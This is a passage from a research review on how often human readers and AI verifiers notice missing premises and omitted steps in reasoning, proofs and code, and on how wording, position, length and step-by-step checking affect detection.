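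Suppose the original reasoning was "A man is cutting the lock off a bicycle. The bicycle belongs to someone else. What he is doing is wrong." Without the second sentence, the argument is missing a premise, because the man might have lost the key to his own lock. But many readers would assume he was a thief and not notice the missing step.

The table shows how often people said there was an error. The last two columns separate cases where the model's verdict matched the dataset's answer from cases where it did not.

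| Reasoning | All cases | Verdict matched | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

After we subtract the 15.5% of people who flagged reasoning with no planted flaw, the detection rates fall to about 24 percentage points for omissions, 54 for contradictions and 51 for invented details. People were therefore about twice as good at noticing contradictions and invented details as at noticing omissions.

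They were also much more likely to report an error when the verdict was wrong, even if Park and colleagues had planted nothing. These reports may not all have been false alarms, because a wrong verdict must have some flaw in the reasoning behind it, even if the people who checked that reasoning for the experiment found none. The 4% in the column for correct verdicts is probably a better estimate of the false-alarm rate. In that column alone, the net detection rate for omissions is still much lower, at 27 points against 51 and 47 for the other two kinds of error.

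People who missed a planted flaw trusted the model about as much as people who had seen reasoning without one. On a seven-point scale, their average trust was 3.12, compared with 3.23 among people who saw unflawed reasoning and 1.99 among people who noticed a flaw. Because people missed omissions most often, omissions reduced trust in the model the least.

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded by adding words such as "definitely" and "clearly" or "might" and "perhaps". People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged cases, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The three planted flaws alone average 58%, so these figures must also include reasoning with no planted flaw, and some of the drop could be a fall in false alarms. However, the drop was largest for omissions. Confident wording seems to have made people less likely to look for problems, but it made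 no clear difference to how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the model.

The participants were not expert reviewers, and a moral judgment has no agreed standard for which premises an author must state. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the deleted sentences too obvious to state. The experiment is good evidence about how ordinary users read an AI's explanation, but weaker evidence about how a specialist would check a proof.

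### Does an omission count as an error?

Park and colleagues also gave the task to six AI models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Individual models caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details.

In a further test, Park and colleagues ran a model five times on each of 150 examples, 50 for each type of flaw. It identified the contradictions in 100% of runs, the invented details in 95.6% and the omissions in only 28.4%. If the model had had an independent 28.4% chance of catching every omission in every run, it would have caught about four-fifths of them at least once. It actually caught 42%, finding those in about two-thirds of runs and the rest in none, so asking the same model again would not have helped much.

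Changing the question did help. When Park and colleagues asked an AI judge only about factual or logical errors, as they had asked people, it caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the unflawed reasoning. When they defined the three kinds of flaw and asked which was present, it caught 79% of omissions with the same false-alarm rate. A third version, which told the judge to check specifically for a missing premise, raised detection to 90% but also raised the false-alarm rate to 50%.

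In the first version, the judge had seemed almost unable to detect omissions, with only 11 points between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Much of the problem was apparently that the judge did not count a missing premise as an error until it was told to in the question.

The same could be true of people, but Park and colleagues asked them only the first version of the question. A participant who noticed a missing premise but counted only false statements as errors would have answered "no". Similarly, two of Weber's mathematicians accepted a proof even though they could name the theorem it left out. The 39.4% therefore measures how often people reported an omission as an error, and some of the other 60.6% may also have noticed the omission.

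## How often do AI verifiers notice missing steps?

Researchers have tested AI verifiers in two ways. Some delete a step from a sound solution. They know exactly what is missing, so they can measure how often verifiers detect gaps, but readers may not need the deleted step. Other researchers collect flawed solutions that AI models wrote without being asked to make mistakes, and have experts mark the flaws. These flaws are more realistic, but the experts usually give gaps and wrong statements the same label.

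### When experimenters delete a step

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested four small open models, with about 2 to 26 billion parameters, as judges of worked solutions to grade-school word problems. Madiraju prepared three versions of each of 150 solutions: one intact, one with a required step deleted and one with an invented supporting fact. The judge had to say whether the answer followed. The table shows how often each judge said it did not.

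| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges therefore passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest judge flagged seven of these solutions and three of the intact ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but it flagged 44 of the solutions with an invented fact. Madiraju had predicted that judges would instead be more lenient towards invented facts than towards gaps. The largest judge's result fits the earlier evidence from answer keys and deleted lines, although the three smaller judges showed no such difference.

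Many of these passes may have been reasonable. Suppose a solution reads "3 trays of 12 rolls make 36 rolls. At $2 each, 36 rolls sell for $72." If we delete the first sentence, a judge who has the question can still see where the 36 came from, and the answer still follows. Madiraju also notes that the judges had to say whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step. The deletions therefore mostly tested whether judges tolerate missing steps rather than missing premises. The instructions matter a lot, since Park and colleagues more than doubled an AI judge's detection of omissions by telling it that omissions counted.

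The experiment also included no solutions with plain arithmetic errors, so we can't tell whether Qwen2.5-3B overlooks omissions in particular or approves almost any solution.

Another of Madiraju's experiments shows how easily a model can fill in a missing quantity. Madiraju deleted or falsified one intermediate quantity in each chain of reasoning and measured how often Gemma-4-E2B still reached the correct answer.

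| Position of the change | Quantity deleted | Quantity falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

When the deletion came late, the model nearly always recovered, presumably because the earlier work determined what was missing. This ability helps a model answer questions, but it could lead a model acting as a judge to overlook the gap. However, this experiment used one small model and measured its answers, not its verdicts on someone else's reasoning.

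Models can also stop noticing a missing premise when someone supplies a made-up one. One word problem gave no price for some items that a person called Jones had. Madiraju asked for the total in dollars and added the irrelevant premise that Jones was born in Ohio. The model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the added premise was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Across the four models, the share of responses that called the question unanswerable was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the made-up premise could be used to calculate an answer.

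Madiraju notes that if the person asking says the price is $3, calculating with $3 is ordinary conditional reasoning, and that the prompt didn't tell the models to reject such premises. Using the number is more worrying when it comes from a retrieved document or another AI system, neither of which has the authority to set the premises.

Madiraju also tried to fix the problem by telling Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and correct rejections of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. The test used one prompt on one small model, which was answering questions rather than judging solutions, so it is weak evidence about whether a better prompt would help a verifier.

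### Removing steps at random

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) also removed steps from solutions in *From Proof to Program*, but their figures are easy to misread. They were studying how mathematical solutions change when a model can run Python code. Among other measures, they compared solutions written with and without Python using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

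To test whether this comparison was stable, the researchers took pairs of solutions that the reward model had accepted, randomly removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps from both, and scored them again. The reward model gave both solutions in a pair the same verdict in 89%, 86% and 81% of cases respectively.

These figures measure agreement between two solutions, which agree if the reward model accepts both or rejects both. They are not detection rates or the shares of damaged solutions that still passed. With 20% of the steps removed, the reward model accepted one solution and rejected the other in 19% of pairs. It may have accepted both solutions in all the other pairs, or rejected both, so its rejection rate could be anywhere from 9.5% to 90.5%.

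The paper by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues is more helpful on how gaps arise when nobody inserts them on purpose. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The model ran a Python script, found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

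They are the only solutions, but a search up to some bound can't show that by itself. The missing step is short. If n is the smallest of the six numbers, two of the products add up to at least 2n² + 6n + 2, while the third is at most n² + 9n + 20. The first expression is larger whenever n is greater than 6, so the script only had to check values of n from 1 to 6.

For each model, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read the ten solutions that their measures ranked most suspicious, and found that 54% used computation in place of reasoning. All of these solutions had the correct final answer. A reward model that scores one step at a time may well pass a solution like this, because each step can look fine while the argument is incomplete.

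### Weak verifiers approve almost everything

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to 80 recent mathematical olympiad problems. Human annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours on the solutions. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 verifiers, including these six:

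| Verifier | Incorrect steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | First incorrect step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.6% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 25.9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36.5% | 3.0% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The last column comes from a separate task, in which the verifier had to name the first incorrect step in a flawed solution.

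Pandit and colleagues found that, as verifiers got weaker, their error detection rates fell towards zero while their approval of correct steps rose towards 100%. The weaker verifiers approved more correct steps only because they flagged fewer steps of any kind. They also tended to be worse at solving hard problems, which suggests that a verifier needs some minimum mathematical ability to find errors at all.

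The annotators marked every step that depended on an earlier error as incorrect, even if its own logic was fine, so the 780 incorrect steps come from fewer than 780 separate mistakes. A verifier can therefore flag many steps by finding one early error and tracing which steps rely on it.

Pandit and colleagues also read some of the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, and found that it repeatedly accepted claims with too little support. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere, which is like concluding that x² and x are the same polynomial because both are 1 when x = 1. The annotators caught the mistake, but Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the generalisation.

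In the other case, Claude Sonnet 4 had split a proof into cases by the whole-number part m and the fractional part β of a number. It dealt with odd m and β of at least 2/3. The annotators pointed out that it had omitted even m with β below 1/3, as in the number 2.1. Seed-OSS-36B approved this step too.

Some of this leniency may come from the instructions. Pandit and colleagues told their human annotators that a proof is incorrect if it fails to cover a case or makes an unfounded leap. Their prompt for the AI verifiers defined a correct step as one whose content is correct and logically consistent with the earlier steps, and didn't mention omitted cases or insufficient support. A verifier that followed this prompt literally could notice a missing case and still approve the step, so the experiment may understate what the same models could find if given the annotators' instructions.

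The annotators accepted some gaps. If a solution dealt with one case and said that another followed "by a similar argument", they had to check whether it did, and could mark the step as correct if so. Many missing steps that a reader can fill in therefore don't count as errors in Hard2Verify, but a missing premise or an omitted case does.

### Rejecting a proof for the wrong reason

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers university mathematics rather than olympiad problems. One part, VerifierBench, contains 888 AI-written proofs with experts' verdicts and explanations. A verifier has to say whether each proof is valid and why. Another model then compares the verifier's explanation with the experts'.

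Kong and colleagues report true-negative rates, which are the same as detection rates because a "negative" here is an invalid proof. Their stricter version counts a detection only if the verifier's explanation also matched the experts' well enough.

| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
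| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

No verifier found the right fault in more than 56% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of its correct rejections, like the students in Alcock and Weber's study who rejected a flawed proof without finding its flaw. Claude Opus 4.8 missed far more invalid proofs than GPT-5.5 did, but when it rejected one, its reason was nearly always right.

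Models that were good at writing proofs were not necessarily good at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at proving the undergraduate problems, but it had the lowest detection rate of the 11 verifiers.

These rates probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary AI-written proofs. Kong and colleagues chose difficult cases by keeping proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts over several checks.

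Recognising a flaw that somebody has already described is much easier than finding one. The model that compared the explanations, gpt-oss-120b, also appears in the table as a verifier. Given the experts' analysis, it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time about whether an explanation matched. Without that analysis, it detected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between rejecting a solution and explaining its error. Its datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. On one set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

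The best model in each test identified the error in 80% of the flawed medical answers, 69% of the flawed science solutions and 87% of the flawed solutions to university-level mathematics and science questions. One clinician identified the error in 34% of the medical answers. When OpenAI's o3 could also see a correct version of each science solution, it described the right error in 79% of cases.

The part of FindTheFlaws most relevant to missing steps is a set of arguments about whether computer programs work. Each argument reaches the right verdict but gives bad reasons, so, as with the √n proof, a verifier has no wrong answer to use as a clue. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these arguments, and human programmers did so in 26%. However, the programmers often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument, so some of the models' answers counted as misses may have been reasonable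 alternative criticisms.

For the mathematics and science sets, Recchia and colleagues had a GPT-4 model draft most of the flawed solutions, which people then checked and often rewrote. The researchers wanted each solution to have an identifiable first error at a numbered step. This makes grading easier, but it favours errors in the written steps over missing steps. The high scores on these sets are therefore weak evidence of how well AI verifiers notice omissions.

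### What expert referees found in AI proofs

The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. The organisers released the first ten problems in February 2026 and set no formal grading for them. Their paper, *First Proof* (2026), explains that a human expert had to assess the answers because a correct proof might look nothing like the organisers' own.

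OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI came to believe that at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but concluded that one it had been confident about was wrong. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), criticism from experts and the wider community prompted the reassessment.

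The discarded proof was probably the one for problem 2. The Sociable reports two lists of promising attempts, one with five problems (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and another with six that includes problem 2. It presents the longer list as the later one, but the list should have become shorter after OpenAI lost confidence in a proof. These accounts say that the proof was incorrect, but not whether it contained a false claim or lacked something it needed.

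The second batch was graded much more carefully. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 expert referees. At least two referees graded each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. For seven problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For two more, the best solution needed major revisions.

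The referees repeatedly noticed that the AI solutions covered routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by "standard arguments" without giving them. Others cited papers that did not contain the result. The omissions were concentrated where the proof most needed support, which is almost the opposite of deleting a step at random. A verifier that tests every written step and samples the difficult ones lightly would concentrate on the wrong parts of the proof.

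The bad citations are also harder to notice than the unexplained claims, because a phrase like "by standard arguments" shows that something is missing, while a citation looks like support until someone opens the paper. The three systems built by academic teams had tried to check their citations, but Abouzaid and colleagues still found many failures.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses these referee reports to test AI verifiers. The test set leaves out one system's proofs because they had too many errors. Of the remaining 16 proofs, three are correct and the other 13 contain 24 errors in total. The errors are realistic, but with three correct proofs, a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by 33 percentage points.

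### Results from newer models

Kong and colleagues published their results in July 2026, and stronger models than the ones they tested now exist. *SnapJudge* (2026) later tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 17 proofs in which reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had pointed out a flaw, and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. The model scored how serious the problems in each proof were. When one flawed and one correct proof are picked at random, the flawed one has the higher score 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

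That is clearly better than chance, but the model ranked the proofs rather than accepting or rejecting them, so the result is not a detection rate. Its instructions were to assume that every proof had a problem, since all published proofs compress steps, and to copy the exact text behind each complaint. A missing premise has no text to copy, so the model could report one only by quoting a sentence that depended on it.

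*TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for proofs in theoretical computer science. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 vote on each proof, which passes if at least two accept it. Before the vote, another step checks any results the proof cites against the original sources, which is sensible given what the First Proof referees found. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct.

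Ten proofs is a small sample, though. If one accepted proof in five were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no wrong ones about 11% of the time. The check also covered only proofs from a single strong system, and it didn't measure how many sound proofs the panel rejected.

AI judges can also report gaps that don't exist. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared a model's proofs with a more extensive human proof by Heath, and reported that three of the model's proofs omitted a case about cubes. Two experts found that the theorem did not require that case and that all three proofs were correct. A complete reference proof can help a judge find missing steps, but the judge may also treat everything in the reference as necessary.

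### Which tests count gaps separately?

None of the large expert-marked benchmarks reports how many gaps a verifier finds. Hard2Verify has a single label for incorrect steps. If a proof omits a whole case, no written step corresponds to the omission, so the annotators mark the proof's last step as incorrect. A verifier could get credit for flagging that step without detecting the missing case.

Kong and colleagues divide errors into two groups by severity. A fatal error invalidates the argument, while a minor correction or some extra justification can fix a recoverable one. A missing premise or a wrong sign could fall into either group. The First Proof referees' categories also depend on how much work a repair would take.

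Fatahi Bayat and colleagues counted missing steps directly, using GPT-5 to list the steps of a reference solution that a model's solution lacked. Even in solutions with the correct final answer, models left out on average 46% of the reference steps when they worked without Python and 49% when they could use it. However, a complete solution that takes a different route also lacks many of the reference steps, so we can't use these figures to work out how many solutions had gaps.

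Another approach is to check completeness as a separate requirement. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) accept a solution only if its final answer is right and gpt-oss-120b finds that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. On 200 solutions, this filter's verdicts matched GPT-5.4's judgments of the full proofs 93.5% of the time, after people had resolved the disagreements. That is much better than gpt-oss-120b's performance on VerifierBench, probably because the solutions are to competition problems with known answers. But a false step or a missing one would fail the completeness check, so it doesn't separate the two either.

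The data for a separate count may already exist. The annotators for Hard2Verify, VerifierBench and FindTheFlaws wrote explanations of what was wrong with many of the flawed solutions. Someone could use those explanations to sort the flaws into missing steps and wrong statements, then recalculate each verifier's detection rate for each type without collecting new proofs.

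## How do length and position affect the chance of missing a gap?

Suppose a derivation has 40 steps, and one of them doesn't follow from the earlier ones because the author left something out. A reader who has time to check only 10 steps, chosen at random, has a 25% chance of checking that one. For a 90% chance, the reader would have to check 36 steps.

The reader also has to notice the gap. Suppose a reader who checks the step with the gap notices it 40% of the time, about the share of omissions that people reported in the experiment by Park and colleagues. A reader who checks all 40 steps then misses the gap 60% of the time, and one who checks 10 misses it 90% of the time. Spot checks help even less if the author has left out a whole case of a proof, because there may be no step to check.

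More readers help if they are independent, meaning that one reader missing the gap doesn't change the chance that the next reader misses it. If each reader has a 60% chance of missing the gap, three independent readers all miss it 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 of the time, or about 22%.

### Readers who share a blind spot

Real readers are rarely independent. Suppose that half of all gaps are ordinary ones, which each reader notices 80% of the time. The other half are missing a premise that everyone in the field takes for granted, so nobody notices these gaps. Each reader still finds 40% of gaps overall, but three readers together miss just over 50%, and a hundred readers would do hardly any better.

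Copies of the same AI model are especially likely to miss the same omissions, as Park and colleagues found in repeated runs of one model.

A majority vote among several readers is less likely to catch a gap than a single reader if each one usually misses it. If three independent readers each have a 40% chance of noticing the gap, at least two will notice it only 35% of the time. Pandit and colleagues found that majority votes among up to 16 runs of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, were barely better than a single run when its reasoning was set to low. Setting the reasoning to high raised a single run's score from about 60 to 71 out of 100, a larger gain than voting gave.

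We could instead act on a flag from any one reader, but this would cause more false alarms. A reader who wrongly flags 2% of sound steps will flag at least one step in about 55% of sound 40-step proofs, since 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55. With three such readers working independently, at least one will flag a step in about 91% of these proofs. To flag only 5% of them, a single reader could wrongly flag no more than about one step in 800.

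This calculation assumes that false alarms fall at random, but in practice they may cluster. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5.6% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify, where the average solution has about nine steps. If false alarms occurred randomly at that rate, about 40% of correct solutions of average length would contain at least one, but GPT-5 flagged a step in only 14% of the fully correct solutions. Many of its false alarms were probably in solutions that also contained real errors, where they did less harm.

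### Position, depth and length

None of this arithmetic depends on where in the 40 steps the gap is. To find out whether gaps in the middle are harder to notice, we have to separate three things:

- Position is where the gap falls in the text.
- Depth is the length of the chain of earlier steps that the flawed step rests on.
- Length is how much text there is to read in total.

In a proof that checks 40 separate cases, case 20 is near the middle but doesn't depend on any of the others. In a 40-line calculation where each line follows from the one before, line 20 is in the same position but depends on all 19 lines before it. If readers miss more gaps in line 20 than in case 20, position can't be the reason.

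In most derivations, position and depth increase together. Madiraju's early, middle and late deletions differed in both, so we can't tell from them which one mattered.

### The order of files in code review

The best controlled evidence about people comes from code review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files of Java code. Two of the files each had a planted defect. One function was supposed to give a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but it only tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other function calculated shipping costs and lacked a "break", the line that should have stopped the program after it handled the United Kingdom, so the program went on to the default rule and doubled the cost.

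Half the reviewers, roughly, saw the discount file first and the shipping file last. The others saw them the other way round.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 left out of the discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

This design isolates position well because both groups reviewed the same amount of code, and Fregnan and colleagues made sure that the two defective files did not depend on each other. Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which suggests that they gave the later code less attention. Most did not think position had affected what they found.

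Only the discount result is statistically significant. The missing "break" is the clearer example of an omission, because the discount defect is also a wrong symbol, ">" instead of "≥". The experiment is too small to show that position matters for wrong statements but not for gaps. The true drop for the missing "break" could be anywhere from zero to more than 25 percentage points.

The experiment also says nothing about the middle, because Fregnan and colleagues never put a defect in the second, third or fourth file.

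If position has an effect like this, reviewers who read the files in the same order are more likely to miss the same defects, because they all tire at the same place. Three otherwise independent reviewers who all saw the discount file last would all miss the defect 26% of the time. Reversing the order for one of them would cut this to 16%, but it would raise the chance that all three miss a similar defect in the first file from 6% to 10%.

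Larger studies of real projects are harder to interpret. Fregnan and colleagues found that later files in GitHub pull requests received fewer comments, even after they allowed for the size of each change and several other factors. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it did so as part of a bug fix. The rate was 56.7% for files in first position and 61.5% for files in 30th.

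That is a small difference on a crude measure, which classes more than half of all files as buggy. The comparison also mixes position with length, since only pull requests with at least 30 files have a 30th file. Length had a clearer effect on attention. Each extra file cut the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would cut them by about 60%. But the rate of hidden bugs did not rise steadily with the number of files. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for the largest.

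### Where AI verifiers miss flaws in long texts

Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, came closest to testing the same gap in different places in a text. They took 15 real security vulnerabilities, put the vulnerable code at different points in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters, and asked six models to find it. They varied position and file size separately and kept the vulnerable code the same.

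In the longer files, the models did worse the closer the vulnerability was to the end, and when they guessed wrongly, they tended to point to something near the beginning. Position had a stronger effect than file size.

These vulnerabilities resemble gaps because they typically involve a missing safeguard. In one example from the paper, a program built a file path from a username without making the name safe first, so someone could choose a name that led to a different folder. This is similar to the bank-transfer function that never checks whether the amount is positive. However, the models had an easier job than a verifier looking for an unknown gap, because Sovrano and colleagues told them which type of vulnerability to look for and there was a line they could point to.

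Splitting the files into smaller pieces increased the share of vulnerabilities the models found by an average of 37% in relative terms, but also produced more false alarms. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, all now well behind the best available, so the pattern may have changed.

Benchmarks of written reasoning give more evidence about length than about position. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li et al., 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long solutions by AI models in which experts marked the sections that contained errors. Language models acting as verifiers did markedly worse on solutions of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. The performance of process reward models, which scored one section at a time, varied less with length but was worse overall.

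Some of that decline may have come from difficulty, because models tend to write more about harder problems. Difficulty can lower scores sharply. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark for finding the first wrong step in mostly easier solutions. When Pandit and colleagues gave it the same task on olympiad solutions, it scored 2.5.

In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using simple addition. They started with a row of four-digit numbers, added each neighboring pair to get a shorter row, and repeated this until one number was left. Half of the resulting triangles had a wrong digit in one of the sums. A starting row of two numbers needs one sum, while a starting row of eight needs 28 sums in seven layers.

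When Qwen2.5-72B checked a whole triangle at once, its score fell from 99.6 for two starting numbers to 49.5 for eight. The score combines how often it passed correct triangles and how often it located the error in incorrect ones. When it checked each sum separately, it scored about 98 at every size. The drop therefore came from checking many sums together, since the deeper sums were not much harder on their own. The smallest model's score fell from 97.1 to 70.7 even when it checked one sum at a time, partly because a small chance of a mistake on each sum adds up over the 28 sums in a triangle with eight starting numbers.

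### How depth can hide a flaw or reveal it

Depth matters differently, because a flaw early in a chain can affect every step after it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) distinguishes an ungrounded step, which the available information does not support, from a propagated error, which follows correctly from an earlier wrong step. A verifier that confuses the two may flag the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) makes the related point that a step can look plausible until its consequences appear later.

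Suppose line 5 of a proof says that a sequence increases and therefore tends to infinity, and line 30 uses the fact that every term is below 1. A reader who missed the gap at line 5 may notice the contradiction at line 30. A long chain of consequences can therefore help a verifier when the missing premise is false.

If the missing premise is true, as it is for √n, no later contradiction will reveal the gap.

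### Do language models still neglect the middle?

The idea that models neglect the middle of their input comes mainly from a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and found that the models did worst when that document was in the middle. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalysed some of their data to separate the effect of position from that of length. For the one model it examined, moving the answer among 20 documents made more difference than going from 10 documents to 30 with the answer first, which made almost none.

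Some recent models still have this weakness. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on school-level word problems surrounded by filler text, about 8,000 tokens in all. With the problem in the middle, Kimi K2.5 solved 40% of the 50 problems and a Qwen model solved 4%. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 percentage points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. A verifier can't use this remedy, or the "missing line" marks in AbsenceBench, unless it already knows where the gap is.

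Models don't always do worst in the middle, though. In *MGAL* (2026), a set of tests on long documents, they did worst there on tasks about words and paragraphs, but most did best there when choosing a missing sentence. This was apparently because they relied on overlapping words and simple connectives rather than the sentence's role in the paragraph. Further training on long texts can also reduce the problem. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that it made one model, Hunyuan-A13B, much better at retrieving information from the middle.

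These results may not apply to proofs. A 40-step derivation may be only a few pages long, while many of these tests use much longer texts. More importantly, the models were looking for information that was in the text or solving a given problem, and neither task requires noticing that a premise is missing.

### Moving the same omission

Very little of the evidence on position and length concerns gaps. Fregnan and colleagues planted two omissions, one of which was also a wrong symbol, and Sovrano and colleagues used missing safeguards. DeltaBench mixes many kinds of error, and every flaw in the number triangles is a wrong sum. Nobody in these studies removed a step from a proof and tested whether readers were more likely to miss the gap when it was in the middle.

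Such an experiment needs a proof whose parts can go in any order. For example, to prove that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n, we can show separately that it is divisible by 2, 3 and 5. The argument for 5 can check each possible remainder when n is divided by 5. An experimenter could delete the case of remainder 3 and then put the argument for 5 first, second or third. This would change the position of the omission without changing the omission itself, its depth or the length of the proof.

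A longer proof with eight interchangeable parts would give eight positions to compare. The experimenter could test length by adding sound parts unrelated to the gap. They could test depth by making the flawed part rest on a longer or shorter chain of earlier results. Complete versions of each proof would provide the false-alarm rate. Versions with a wrong statement in the same place would show whether position affects gaps and wrong statements differently. Readers would have to say what was missing, not just reject the proof.

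The experimenter would need about 360 independent readings at each of two positions to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30% between them. These readings would be much cheaper to get from AI models than from mathematicians. But repeated runs of one model on the same proof are not independent, so the experimenter would also need hundreds of different proofs.

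## Does checking a derivation step by step expose its gaps?

Qwen2.5-72B checked large number triangles much more accurately one sum at a time than all at once. The triangles are unusually easy to split up, because each sum shows which two numbers it adds. The lines of a proof rarely show what they depend on, so a verifier that checks them one at a time must first work this out, and may find that a line depends on something missing from the proof.

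Splitting the √n proof into its two claims isn't enough to expose the gap, because both claims are true. The verifier also has to ask what justifies the step from one line to the next, and methods of step-by-step checking differ mainly in how strictly they require that justification.

### Structured proofs

Mathematicians could make checking easier by writing proofs differently. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommended one way to do this in the 1990s. In *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, Eunji Park (2026) describes his format as hierarchical, with named steps that let readers move between an outline and its details. Each step has its own proof, which names the earlier steps it uses and may consist of smaller steps. Lamport's rule of thumb was to keep splitting steps until the lowest ones seemed obvious, then split those once more.

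In this format, a complete version of the √n proof might look like this:

1. √n increases with n. *Proof:* a larger number has a larger square root.
2. For any positive M, some n has √n > M. *Proof:* take any n greater than M².
3. √n tends to infinity. *Proof:* by steps 1 and 2 and the definition of tending to infinity.

The student's version has no step 2. To justify step 3, the student would have to cite step 1 and the definition, but the definition requires the sequence to exceed every M, which step 1 doesn't show. The student would probably notice the gap before any verifier saw the proof.

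Few mathematicians write this way, so most of the recent work is about recovering a similar structure from proofs that people or AI models have already written.

### Checking each step against its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had language models add the missing references to worked solutions. Their algorithm has four stages:

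1. For each step, the model lists the earlier steps that it relies on. The list should be just long enough to verify the step.
2. The model checks the step on its own for mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation.
3. The model checks whether the step is logically consistent with the listed premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
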